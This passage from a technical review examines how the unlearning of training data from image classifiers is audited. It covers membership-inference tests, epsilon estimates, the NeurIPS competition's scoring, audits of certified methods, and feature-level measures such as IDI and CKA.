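| LiRA | 96.6 | 30.8 |
| RMIA | 79.7 | 75.9 |
| Confidence threshold for each class | 96.7 | 72.3 |
| BlindMI, one-class version | 99.9 | 78.5 |

RMIA compares the model's confidence with that of reference models, and BlindMI compares the model's outputs with its outputs on known non-members. LiRA appears excellent on the original model, but when tested on a model that never trained on the forget set, it still classifies 69% of that set as training data. An auditor who relied on it would reject perfect unlearning. Chen and colleagues generally used only five shadow models, which is too few for LiRA to perform at its best. When a whole class was removed, LiRA was the best test, averaging 94.4%, while the quantile test did worse than guessing.

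A fixed-data audit checks the membership test without using the unlearned model. In a *fixed-model audit*, the auditor uses the retrained model to train an attack that separates its retain set from the test set, then applies the same attack to each unlearned model. The closer the attack's accuracy on an unlearned model is to its accuracy on the retrained model, the better the unlearning.

Chen and colleagues used this audit to compare SalUn with another approximate method, SFR-on. Under most of the strongest attacks, SFR-on was closer to retraining when one class, or a random 5% or 10% of the data, was removed, and SalUn was closer when 50% was removed. But other attacks reversed the order. Some disagreement is expected because this audit compares accuracies with the retrained model's on a single split, the approach that failed in the six-photograph example.

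Mirlach and colleagues' results show the same problem. After the removal of 1% of CIFAR-10, their own method, ReGUn, had the smallest average gap from retraining with a membership test based on RMIA. With a simpler test based on the model's loss, ReGUn dropped to fourth and SalUn came first. The top four methods' average gaps were within 0.25 points of each other with the loss-based test, less than the variation between runs, so neither ranking is very secure.

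An auditor can reduce this problem by using a fixed-data audit to choose tests before looking at any unlearned model. If the chosen tests then give different results, the auditor should rely on the most successful one, because a leak that one test finds is real even if the others miss it. Averaging the scores would hide that leak. However, trying more tests makes it more likely that one will succeed by luck, so the auditor should confirm the result on new examples.

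### Does the test find the most exposed people?

Suppose a test can identify 100 out of 1,000 forgotten people with certainty, but has to guess about the other 900 and about 1,000 people whose data the model never used. It will be right 52.5% of the time on average. Another test might reach the same accuracy from a tiny increase in confidence about everyone, without reliably identifying anyone. Average accuracy doesn't distinguish these two results, although the first is much worse for the people concerned.

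For this reason, many papers report the *true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate*. The tester sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags only, say, 1% of unseen examples, then measures the share of forgotten examples it still flags. Guessing would flag 1% of them. In the example, the test that identifies 100 people would flag about 11% of the forgotten group, while the test with the tiny increase would flag about 1.4% if confidence follows a normal distribution.

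Naderloui and colleagues used this measure when they found that exposed images were much easier to detect after gradient ascent than after SCRUB. Average accuracy would have hidden the difference, because their attack, RULI, was correct 68.5% of the time for one method and 68.3% for the other.

A test with high average accuracy can be almost useless by this measure. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the quantile test was right 80.5% of the time but detected only 0.24% of members at a 0.1% false positive rate. RMIA was right less often, 75.3% of the time, but detected 9.4% of members at that rate. On CIFAR-10, RMIA detected none.

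The opposite measure fixes the share of members that the test misses and reports the share of non-members it correctly rules out. It suits a copyright owner who wants to miss almost no members and can check false alarms by hand. With 0.1% of members missed, RMIA ruled out 48% of non-members on CIFAR-100, and the test with a confidence threshold for each class ruled out 61%.

#### How RULI looks for exposed images

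RULI is a per-example attack, like U-LiRA. Naderloui and colleagues train 90 shadow models and rotate every target image through three roles, so that about 30 models retain it, 30 unlearn it and 30 never train on it. For each image, RULI estimates the distribution of the recorded values in each role, without assuming that it is normal. It then uses these distributions to run the separate privacy and efficacy tests.

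One experiment mixed 600 exposed images with 600 random ones and measured the RULI attack only on the exposed images. With 1% false positives, RULI's detection rate was on average about 12 times as high as that of a population attack aimed at the same images on CIFAR-10, and nine times as high on CIFAR-100.

On Tiny-ImageNet, an audit using the population attack would have passed SCRUB. For random images, the attack was 49.8% accurate and detected 1.0% of them at a 1% false positive rate, about what guessing would achieve. RULI was 57.0% accurate and detected 6.0% at the same false positive rate.

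RULI's accuracy also depends on what else is in the forget set. Its accuracy on exposed images was 54.5% when SCRUB unlearned only those images, but 68.3% when SCRUB unlearned them together with well-protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that unlearning in batches averages the updates, so the exposed images don't get the larger changes they need. An auditor should therefore mix exposed images with ordinary ones in the forget set.

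Training the shadow models is the most computationally demanding part of RULI, and Naderloui and colleagues say the method may be impractical for large language models. Its detection rates can also depend on very few images. Several of the experiments used 250 unseen images, so a 1% limit on the false-positive rate allows only two false positives. Even a threshold that flags none of the 250 could have an actual false-positive rate of about 1.2%. An auditor who wants to report results at a 0.1% false-positive rate needs several thousand unseen examples.

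### Tests that need few or no extra models

Mirlach and colleagues' test is an offline version of RMIA that needs only four reference models, all trained on the retain set. Offline means that the tester doesn't have to train any models on the example in question. For each image, the test compares the audited model's probability for the correct label with the reference models' average:

score = log(audited model's probability / average reference probability)

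If the audited model has 90% confidence on a clear photograph and the reference models average 60%, the score is log(1.5), or 0.41. If it has 30% confidence on a blurry photograph and the reference models average 10%, the score is log(3), or 1.10. The blurry photograph is more suspicious, even though the model is less confident about it. An auditor who already has several retrained models can use them as the references, so the test takes almost no extra computation.

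Four models can give a rough average, but not a good estimate of how much retrained models normally vary on one photograph. Using the reference models also didn't always help. On the original Tiny-ImageNet model, the offline test had an AUC of 87.8%, while the simpler test, which uses only the model's loss, reached 94.7%. Mirlach and colleagues acknowledge that no set of such attacks can certify that nothing has leaked.

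Sun and colleagues avoid both shadow models and trained attacks. They object that most attacks learn to separate members from non-members, then have to judge forgotten examples, which may resemble neither. They prove an upper limit on an attack's error that rises with this mismatch. The limit doesn't show how large the error actually is, but over-forgetting is a clear case in which the mismatch causes problems.

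Their method, SMI, estimates what share of the forget set looks unseen. It takes the unlearned model's internal features for known members, known non-members and forgotten examples, and treats the forgotten group as a mixture of the other two:

forgotten distribution ≈ (1 − ρ) × member distribution + ρ × non-member distribution

If a feature averages 10 for members, 4 for non-members and 5.5 for forgotten examples, ρ is 0.75, meaning forgetting is 75% complete. The basic version of SMI matches how the features vary together. The more accurate version, SMI-M, compares the groups' averages after a transformation that captures more of each distribution's shape. Both versions resample the forget set to show how much the estimate could vary.

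SMI is much faster than training shadow models. On CIFAR-100, the basic version took about one second and SMI-M took four, after a 45-second pass to calculate the model's outputs. Training a single shadow model took 41 minutes.

For a ResNet-18 that had to forget 5% of CIFAR-100, SMI-M estimated 63% forgetting after fine-tuning, 76% after SCRUB and 90% after retraining. The figure for retraining should be 100%, so SMI-M doesn't quite pass the retraining check, and SCRUB's 76% is closer to complete forgetting than it looks. RULI and LiRA classified 83% and 87% of the forget set as unseen by the retrained model, and Sun and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that SMI-M is more accurate. But a test that always answered "unseen" would score 100%, so an auditor should also confirm that SMI-M gives the original model a score near zero.

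Because ρ cannot exceed 1, over-forgetting can look like success in SMI. If the forgotten examples above averaged 2 instead of 5.5, they would be well beyond the non-members, but the estimate would stop at 100%. SMI also needs about 20 examples per class, and it describes the forget set as a whole, so an auditor could miss one exposed person among a thousand. Sun and colleagues found that SMI fails if someone uses adversarial examples to fake unlearning, although the estimate can then be abnormal enough for the auditor to notice.

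## Measuring the distance from retrained models

A membership score depends on the test, its threshold and the examples, so scores from different audits are hard to compare. *Epsilon* (ε), a measure taken from differential privacy, is more general because it limits how well any test can tell unlearned models from retrained ones. Nobody can calculate ε exactly for a deep network, but an auditor can estimate it from a test's errors or show that it is above a certain value.

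### What epsilon and delta mean

Let U be the model that unlearning produces and R the model that retraining produces. Both vary with the random seed. A method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set S of possible models:

P(U is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(R is in S) + δ

P(R is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(U is in S) + δ

Under (ε, δ)-unlearning, the probability that an unlearned model has any given property is at most e^ε times the probability that a retrained model has it, plus a small allowance δ. The same bound holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, unlearned and retrained models have identical distributions, and unlearning is exact.

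The allowance δ covers rare outcomes that only unlearned models produce. Suppose 1% of unlearned models give a forgotten photograph a confidence score that no retrained model ever gives it. If δ is 0, no finite ε satisfies the definition, however well the other 99% match. A δ of 0.01 would permit these cases, but that is large enough to allow a serious leak, so δ should be much smaller in practice.

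The table shows what ε permits when δ is 0. The accuracy column assumes that half of the models are unlearned and half retrained.

| ε | Highest possible accuracy of any test (%) | Most unlearned models a test can detect with 1% false positives (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95.3 | 20.1 |
| 6.2 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

A guarantee with an ε of 0.1 is strong, while one with an ε of 6.2 promises almost nothing.

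Triantafillou and colleagues use a version of the definition that applies to one dataset and one forget set. *Evaluation for the NeurIPS Machine Unlearning Competition* (2023) calls it a "formal but non-worst case notion" of unlearning. A low ε on random photographs therefore doesn't show that ε would be low on highly memorised ones.

### Estimating epsilon from a test's errors

Suppose a test labels each model "unlearned" or "retrained". A false positive is a retrained model that it labels unlearned, and a false negative is an unlearned model that it labels retrained. FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors. (Triantafillou and colleagues name the errors the other way round, but the result is the same.)

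Let S be the set of models that the test labels unlearned. An unlearned model is in S with probability 1 − FNR and a retrained model with probability FPR, so the definition requires:

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

Solving for ε, and repeating the step for the models that the test labels retrained, gives two lower limits. The estimate is the larger of them:

ε estimate = max{ log((1 − δ − FNR) / FPR), log((1 − δ − FPR) / FNR) }

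The logarithms are natural. With δ at 0, 5% false positives and 40% false negatives, the limits are log(0.60/0.05), about 2.48, and log(0.95/0.40), about 0.87. The estimate is the larger limit, 2.48, which means an unlearned model is 12 times as likely as a retrained one to be labeled "unlearned".

This test is right 77.5% of the time on average. Another test with false-positive and false-negative rates of 22.5% has the same accuracy, but its ε estimate is only log(0.775/0.225), or 1.24. Like the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, ε favors tests that are rarely wrong when they raise an alarm.

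The auditor measures error rates on only a sample of models. If the 5% and 40% came from 100 retrained and 100 unlearned models, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 11.3% and 50.3%, the upper ends of their 95% confidence intervals. Putting those rates into the formula gives an ε of about 1.48. The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.48, although the best estimate is 2.48.

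The sample size also caps the estimate. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest error rate above zero is 1/512. If both rates are that low, the estimate is log 511, or about 6.2. An error rate of zero would make the formula infinite, but 512 trials without an error are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.6%. An estimate near 6.2 therefore means the test separated the models about as well as we could detect with this sample size, and the real ε may be much larger.

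### The competition's forgetting score

The competition organisers estimated ε separately for each forgotten photograph:

1. They ran the photograph through N unlearned and N retrained models and recorded each model's logit-scaled confidence in the correct age group.
2. They tried many rules for separating the two groups of values. Some rules used a single threshold. Others used a range between two thresholds, which works better when one group is tightly clustered and the other is spread out.
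3. They calculated ε from each rule's error rates and kept the largest, since unlearning has to withstand the strongest attack.
4. They converted each photograph's ε into points and averaged the points over the forget set.

Comparing outputs is a valid way to find failures. Outputs are calculated from the weights, so if the outputs have a large ε, the weights must have one too. But similar outputs do not show that the weights are similar.

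If a rule made no errors of either kind, the organisers set ε to infinity. If only one error rate was zero, they discarded the rule, assuming the zero came from too few samples.

The points depend on which bin ε falls into, with each bin 0.5 wide:

points = 2 / 2^n, where n is the bin number

The paper's text numbers the bins from 1, but its printed formula rounds ε/0.5 down, which makes the first bin 0. This report numbers them from 1, so the best possible score is 1. Starting at 0 would double every score without changing the ranking. An ε of 0.3 earns 1 point, 0.7 earns half a point, and 2.48, which falls in the fifth bin, earns 1/16. To get the final score, the organisers multiplied the average by the ratio of the unlearned models' retain accuracy to the retrained models', and then by the same ratio for test accuracy.

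Averaging the points can favour a method that fails some people badly. Suppose method A leaves an ε of 1.2 on all four forgotten photographs, while method B leaves 0.3 on two and 5 on the other two. Method B scores 0.50 and method A scores 0.25, even though someone with the right test could pick out the two photographs with an ε of 5 almost every time.

Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε in the forget set, but worried it would be too pessimistic and found that many methods had similar worst cases. Leaving it out is reasonable for ranking competition entries, but a privacy audit should also report the worst values, because they differ in ways that matter to individuals. An entry called Forget left very few photographs with an ε above 4, unlike other leading entries. Some photographs came close to the maximum under all 12 methods compared.

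#### Why a perfect method would not get full marks

The organisers used the same models to choose the best rule and to measure its errors, which makes the rule look better than it is. Suppose unlearning is perfect, but the six highest confidences happen to come from five unlearned models and one retrained model. A threshold just below them flags 5 of the 512 unlearned models and 1 of the 512 retrained ones. The estimate is then log 5, or about 1.6, and the photograph scores only an eighth of a point.

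When Triantafillou and colleagues measured the errors on fresh models, forgetting scores rose somewhat, but the ranking of methods stayed the same. The score is therefore more reliable for comparing methods than as an absolute measure. An auditor can get a baseline by scoring a second batch of retrained models as if they were unlearned.

With few models, the score can become much less informative. Kleiman and colleagues used 20 pairs of models on CIFAR-10 and got forgetting scores of about 0.02, whether or not they dropped low-influence examples before unlearning. With 20 pairs, the largest finite estimate is log 19, or 2.9, which still earns 0.03 points. Under the published rules, an average of 0.02 therefore means that the test perfectly separated unlearned from retrained models on more than a third of the forget set. Scores that low had little room to get worse, so the lack of change is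 weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that dropping the examples did no harm.

### Comparing distributions with KLoM

*KLoM*, short for KL divergence of margins, measures distance without choosing a threshold. It comes from *Attribute-to-Delete*. For each example, the evaluator calculates the *margin*, which measures how strongly a model favours the correct label over the others, on many retrained and many unlearned models. KLoM is the KL divergence between the two sets of margins:

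KLoM = Σ P(margin) × log(P(margin) / Q(margin))

P is the distribution for retrained models, and Q is the distribution for unlearned models. A score of 0 means the two are identical. If both are normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and their means are 1.0 and 2.0, KLoM is 1²/(2 × 0.5²), or 2. KLoM is also above 0 when only the spread differs. If the means are equal but the unlearned models' standard deviation is 0.25, KLoM is about 0.81.

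*Attribute-to-Delete* used 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models to measure KLoM on forgotten, retained and validation examples. Georgiev, Park and colleagues, who developed KLoM, point out that retraining without the forget set may make a model worse at similar retained examples, so a good unlearned model should get worse at them too. Earlier unlearning methods often had worse KLoM scores overall than the original model with no unlearning.

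A ruined model can pass U-LiRA but not KLoM. A classifier that answers at random treats forgotten and unseen images alike, so U-LiRA finds no evidence that the forgotten images were in the training set. KLoM gives this classifier a bad score because its outputs differ from those of working retrained models.

KLoM can miss rare leaks, though, because it averages over all outcomes. In the earlier example, 1% of unlearned models gave a confidence that no retrained model gave. If the other 99% match perfectly, KLoM is only log(1/0.99), or 0.01, even though no finite ε is large enough when δ = 0. *Attribute-to-Delete* also summarises each group of examples by its mean and 95th percentile, so in a forget set of 100 people, the five highest scores could be far above the reported 95th percentile.

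### Certified unlearning

A *certified* method is mathematically proven to satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning for every forget set, under stated assumptions. The usual approach is to limit how far apart the weights can be with and without the forget set, then add enough random noise to hide the difference. If two models differ by 1 in a single weight and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the best test for telling them apart is right 69% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5, it is right 54% of the time, but that much noise can ruin the model.

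Most proofs assume that the training loss is *convex*, meaning roughly that its graph is shaped like a bowl. Training then has a well-defined lowest point to aim for, and the proof can limit how far deleting data moves it. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and only a few recent methods have proofs that cover them. Two of these are:

- Model clipping, which repeatedly trains on the retain set, shrinks the weights if they are too large and adds noise. It then fine-tunes on the retain set without noise.
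- Rewind-to-delete, which goes back to a saved version of the model, trains it on the retain set and adds noise at the end.

The definition of certified unlearning allows any reference procedure that uses only the retain set, including one that adds the same noise as the unlearning method. A certificate therefore doesn't necessarily guarantee a match with an ordinary retrained model, and it still holds if the noise makes both the unlearned model and the reference model useless.

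### An audit based on many guesses

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, describe an audit that puts a lower bound on ε for a whole forget set. It works like this:

1. The auditor divides a pool of candidate data into m batches. A batch can be a single image.
2. In each run, the auditor randomly picks half of the batches and trains a model on them and the retain set. The unlearning method then has to remove the chosen batches. The model never trains on the others.
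3. Using only the unlearned model's outputs, the auditor guesses which batches were in the training data. The auditor makes r guesses, half "included" and half "not included", and abstains on the remaining batches.
4. The auditor counts the correct guesses. Random guessing would get half of them right on average.
5. After several independent runs, the auditor converts the average count into a value that ε must exceed, with 95% confidence.

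Before guessing, the auditor does 50 calibration runs and, as in U-LiRA, uses them to fit two normal curves for each example, one for when it was forgotten and one for when it was unseen. The auditor then adds up the evidence from the examples in each batch and guesses only on the batches with the strongest evidence either way. Abstaining on doubtful batches raises the bound only up to a point. For gradient ascent on random CIFAR-100 images, the bound was 29.6 with 200 guesses, 90.1 with 2,000 and 66.6 with 4,000.

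This method doesn't work well for certified unlearning, because the noise hides the evidence from small batches. Sarmasarkar and colleagues instead used six batches of 750 images. There are only 20 ways to pick three batches out of six, so they ran separate calibrations for each selection and always guessed the most likely one.

#### From correct guesses to epsilon

If every unlearned model is within ε of the same retrained model, two unlearned models with different forget sets are within 2ε of each other. This limits how much an unlearned model can reveal about the selection. With six batches, the probability of guessing all of them correctly in one run is at most:

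e^(2ε) / (e^(2ε) + 19)

With an ε of 0, this is 5%, the same as picking one of the 20 selections at random. With an ε of 1, it is 28%, so ten perfect runs in a row would have a probability of about 3 in a million. An auditor who saw ten perfect runs could therefore reject an ε of 1. The largest ε that the auditor can reject at the 95% level is about 2.0. (The paper's appendix gives 4.00 for this case, which appears to be the value of 2ε.)

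With more batches and imperfect guesses, the formula is longer but follows the same logic. It does not assume that confidences are normally distributed, so the bound is valid even if the normal curves fit badly, though the guesses will be worse and the bound lower.

### What the audit found

Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-100 and a small model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. On CIFAR-100, the pool was either a random tenth of the training images or images from classes that hardly overlapped with the retain set. These are the lower bounds on ε:

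| Method | CIFAR-100, random images | CIFAR-100, mostly separate classes | Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Ascent steps mixed into fine-tuning | 96–101 | 0–66 | 0.17–14.42 |
| Hessian-based | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |
| Model clipping (certified) | about 0 | about 0 | not tested |

The ranges cover different settings of the same method. The paper's text and tables differ on a few details (one bound is 18 in the text and about 15 in the appendix), but these differences do not affect the table here. Rewind-to-delete, the other certified method, also had very small bounds.

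On Shakespeare, nearly every setting had about the same accuracies, roughly 56% on both the retained and the forgotten text and 53% on the test text, but the bounds ranged from 0.17 to 16.06. Inverting the formula shows that the auditor got about 88% of 100 guesses right after fine-tuning, but only about 56% after gradient ascent. The accuracies alone would have given no reason to prefer one method to the other.

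The Hessian-based method uses the curvature of the loss to estimate how the forget set shifted the weights, then reverses the shift and adds noise. According to Sarmasarkar and colleagues, its certificate assumes a convex loss, which the network they tested does not have. Its bound of 142.5 is higher than that of any method in the table without a certificate. Checking certified methods is the best use of the audit, because a developer could easily cite a published proof without noticing that its assumptions fail.

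A bound of 142.5 corresponds to getting a little over 70% of 3,000 guesses right, so it does not mean the auditor could identify every image. The bound is large because ε here covers the whole forget set, and the modest traces left by each image add up. This ε is therefore not comparable with the competition's ε for a single photograph, which could not exceed about 6.2 unless the separation was perfect.

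#### Is the gap between certified and heuristic methods real?

Sarmasarkar and colleagues describe a sharp separation between certified methods and heuristic ones, which have no applicable proof. Part of that separation comes from how they ran the audit. They audited the certified methods with six batches and 100 runs, so the bound could not have exceeded about 3.2 even if every guess had been right. Those methods could not have received a bound like 80, however much they leaked. For the heuristic methods, they used 4,500 single-image batches and 3,000 guesses, which allowed a bound above 1,000.

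In the paper's own results, the bound for gradient ascent on random images was as high as 90 with single-image batches, but no more than 1.29 with batches of 500. The heuristic methods probably leak more, since 1.29 is still above zero, but the difference under similar settings is much smaller than the main results suggest.

Sarmasarkar and colleagues had good reason to use larger batches for the certified methods. When they guessed batch by batch on a version of model clipping with too little noise for a certificate, the bound was 0.112 with batches of 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100. Smaller batches would probably not have revealed more about the certified versions, which have more noise. Koloskova and Koyejo also helped develop model clipping, so an audit by an unconnected group would be useful.

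The result for rewind-to-delete is weak evidence for another reason. The method's proof requires each training step to use the whole dataset, and the model trained this way had an accuracy of only about 4% on CIFAR-100, so it had learned little that unlearning could remove.

### What a lower bound can support

A high bound can refute a claim that ε is small, but a bound near zero, like a membership score near 50%, can't confirm one. The clearest example is model clipping, where the bound was about zero even though the certified ε was 100,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Either the noise protects the data much better than the proof shows, or the audit is too weak to find the leak.

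Simple models give some idea of how much an audit can miss. Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited a linear model whose certificate came from adding noise directly to its weights. The certified ε was 10, but a simpler test that compared the weights of two groups of models gave a bound of about 2.5, even with access to the weights and 200,000 simulated test samples. The gap could be much larger for a deep network.

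#### The restriction to a delta of zero

The main audit assumes that δ is 0, but the certificates for model clipping and rewind-to-delete rely on normally distributed noise, which requires a δ above 0. Far out in the tails, one normal curve can be any number of times higher than another, so no finite ε covers every outcome. A high bound from this audit would therefore not strictly contradict such a certificate, because the failure might be within what δ allows.

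Sarmasarkar and colleagues derived a version for δ above 0, but it is useless at the scale of their main experiments. Its error term multiplies δ by the number of possible lists of guesses. With 4,500 batches and thousands of guesses, that number is so large that the error term is huge even when δ is one in ten billion. To test a certificate with its stated δ, an auditor would have to use far fewer guesses or a different test.

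#### Damage can look like forgetting

The audit only tests whether unlearned models reveal which batches they were meant to forget. Like RULI's privacy test, it can miss any change that unlearning makes no matter which batches are in the forget set. For example, a model that answers at random would get a bound of zero.

Adding more noise to the Hessian-based method on random CIFAR-100 images shows the problem:

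| Standard deviation of the noise | Lower bound on ε | Retain accuracy (%) | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 142.5 | 69 | 67 | 51 |
| 0.005 | 28.5 | 53 | 51 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 22 | 21 | 19 |

The last model is nearly impossible to detect, but it misclassifies four out of five test images. An auditor should report the bound with retain and test accuracy, and use KLoM or a similar comparison to check whether the model still behaves like a retrained one.

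#### What the auditor needs

The auditor must be able to run the developer's training and unlearning code many times with different data. The audit also assumes that the auditor knows the initial weights and the order in which training uses the data, but not the random noise. Most attackers would know less than this, so the audit is stricter, but it is still fair to the two certified methods because their guarantees hold even against someone with this knowledge.

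One cycle of training and unlearning took 45 to 60 minutes on a single graphics card. Each heuristic method needed 50 calibration runs and 10 test runs, or about two days on one card. The six-batch audit needs 1,000 calibration runs for its 20 selections, plus 100 test runs. These networks were small, and the computation would grow with the model's training time.

The auditor has to choose the training data at random, so the audit, like the SWAP test, can evaluate an unlearning method but not a model already in use.

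## Looking inside the model for what its outputs hide

A network's earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, called its *features*, which the last layer uses to assign a label. An audit that uses only outputs can miss information about the forget set that remains in these features. For example, if a developer edits only the last layer so that the network never names a class, the earlier layers keep everything they learned about that class. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) raised this problem early on.

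### Passing the usual tests in six seconds

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, built a slightly more careful version to show how easily a model can pass the usual tests. *Head distillation* freezes every layer except the last, then trains that layer to imitate the original model with one class masked. If the original gives a photograph 90% for airplane, 6% for bird and 4% for everything else, masking airplane leaves 60% for bird and 40% for the rest. A model retrained without airplanes gives similar answers because it also has to divide its confidence among the remaining classes.

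With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, head distillation took 6.2 seconds, while the five established methods in the comparison took about 30 to 60 times as long. It came closest to the retrained model on a common membership score and second closest in its output probabilities. All six methods misclassified every example from the forgotten class, but head distillation did so while leaving every internal feature unchanged.

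*An Illusion of Unlearning?* found that established methods, too, usually reach similar accuracies whether they change the whole network or only the last layer. With SalUn on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten class was 0% either way, and accuracy on the other classes was 93.2% for the whole network and 93.4% for the last layer. Fine-tuning the whole network on the retain set left 47.7% accuracy on the forgotten class, while fine-tuning only the last layer left 0%. Last-layer fine-tuning would therefore score better on forget accuracy, even though it leaves all the features unchanged.

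This is because, in a well-trained classifier, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the last layer's weights for that class point towards that average. In these experiments, unlearning turned the forgotten class's weights away from the average but mostly left the cluster in place.

Even outputs identical to a retrained model's wouldn't prove that a model has forgotten the data. Suppose the last layer adds two features together. Features of 3 and 1 give a score of 4, but so do 5 and −1. A model could shift the features of every forgotten image in this way without changing any output, and anyone who inspected the features could identify those images. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use this construction in *Erased, but Not Gone* to prove that a model can match a retrained model's outputs on all the training data while its features differ.

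### Training a new last layer

An auditor can find out what the features still contain by discarding the last layer and training a new one on top of the frozen network. Jeon and colleagues did this with a random 2% of the training data, about 1,000 images, including 100 from the forgotten class. The new layer correctly classified at most 41% of the forgotten class's test images on the retrained model, but more than 82% on models unlearned with Bad Teacher, SalUn and random relabelling.

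This test is open to two objections. The new layer trains on labelled images of the forgotten class, so it may be learning the class from them. The features may also come from the retained data, since a network that can recognise leopards and tigers already computes most of the features needed to recognise a lion.

The retrained model partly answers both. It gets the same new layer and the same labelled images, and it learned from the same retained data, so neither explanation accounts for the difference between 41% and 82%. Without that baseline, the test can fail a model that has unlearned perfectly. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, a new last layer recovered 77% of the forgotten class from a retrained model on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it recovered 85%, compared with 75% from the original model, which had trained on the class.

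Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, added an untrained network as a second baseline. Their test needs only five images of the forgotten class. It averages their features and checks whether other images of the class are closest to that average. These are the shares it recovered, averaged over ten forgotten classes and three seeds:

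| Model | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| SalUn with randomly chosen weights | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Retrained | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

The untrained network's 25.5% on CIFAR-10 comes from the colours and textures of the images and from the test itself. Learning the other nine classes adds 16 points. Retained data can't explain the remaining 52 points after SalUn. Choosing the weights at random made no real difference, which suggests that SalUn's method of selecting weights does little to remove a class from the features.

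The test is useless on CIFAR-100. SalUn matches the retrained model exactly, but both score only about three points above a network that has learned nothing, so Habbati and colleagues warn against reading the match as success.

The recovered share also depends on how the evaluator trains the new layer and the network under it, so an auditor can't take a baseline from another paper. For a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, Jeon and colleagues reported at most 41%, Yong and colleagues reported 45%, and *An Illusion of Unlearning?* reported 77%.

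A score far below the baseline isn't a better result either. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* proposes methods that tie the last layer's weights to the average features of each class, and presents it as an advantage that less of the forgotten class can be recovered than after retraining. With one of these methods, the new layer recovered only 31% on CIFAR-10, compared with 77% for the retrained model. That may suit a developer who wants to make a capability hard to restore, but for a deletion request it is over-forgetting.

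### The Information Difference Index

A new last layer tests only the final features. Jeon and colleagues developed the *Information Difference Index* (IDI) to also measure what remains in earlier layers. It uses mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class and is zero if they reveal nothing.

To estimate it at a given layer, the evaluator freezes the network up to that point, resets the later layers to random weights and trains them to tell the forgotten class from the others. The better they do, the higher the estimate. If I is the mutual information at one layer, and both sums run over the layers tested, the index is:

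IDI = Σ (I_unlearned − I_retrained) / Σ (I_original − I_retrained)

Suppose the totals are 1.2 for the original model, 0.4 for the retrained model and 1.0 for the unlearned one. The IDI is then (1.0 − 0.4)/(1.2 − 0.4), or 0.75, so the unlearned model keeps three quarters of the extra information. An IDI of 0 means its features reveal as much as the retrained model's, 1 means as much as the original's, and a negative value means less than the retrained model's.

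These are some of the results for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class:

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.64 | 0 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.10 | 99.99 | 94.99 | 1.014 |
| SalUn | 0.01 | 100.00 | 95.42 | 0.936 |
| Random relabelling | 0.07 | 100.00 | 95.66 | 0.830 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.12 | 0.671 |
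| Sparsity-based | 0.00 | 99.93 | 94.90 | 0.293 |
| COLA | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.36 | 0.010 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 100.00 | 95.37 | −0.056 |
| EU-10 | 0.00 | 99.50 | 93.61 | −0.349 |

SalUn and SCRUB had almost the same accuracies, but SalUn kept nearly all the extra information and SCRUB kept none. SCRUB's success did not carry over to ImageNet, where its IDI was 0.517 after it unlearned five classes.

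Jeon and colleagues designed COLA to remove the kind of information that the index measures, so COLA's near-zero score is weak evidence by itself. But COLA also came close to the retrained model when they trained a new last layer.

EU-10 retrains the last ten layers from scratch on the retain set. Its negative IDI may partly reflect damage to the model, since its test accuracy is two points below the retrained model's. On ImageNet the gap was ten points. Jeon and colleagues warn against using the IDI alone, because a model that has lost information about everything will also have lost information about the forgotten class.

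If no retrained model exists, they suggest using another reasonable model instead. An IDI of 0 then shows only that the unlearned model matches that substitute.

### Comparing how models represent images

The IDI measures one kind of information. A broader approach compares the features of two models directly, usually with *centered kernel alignment* (CKA). Let X be a table of one model's features, with a row for each image, and let Y be the same for the other model. After subtracting each feature's average:

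CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ × ‖YYᵀ‖)

XXᵀ records how similar the first model's features are for every pair of images, and YYᵀ does the same for the second model. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Swapping two internal units changes the distance between weights but not CKA.

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, used CKA in a much larger test than those in most unlearning papers. They applied nine unlearning methods to remove 100 random classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, then compared features on three other image collections, including Office-Home (everyday objects) and CUB (birds). Their accuracy score is a version of tug-of-war with four accuracies, so 1 is a perfect match.

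| Model | Accuracy score | CKA with retrained, Office-Home | CKA with retrained, CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.898 | 0.821 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.916 | 0.847 |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.907 | 0.832 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.689 | 0.638 |
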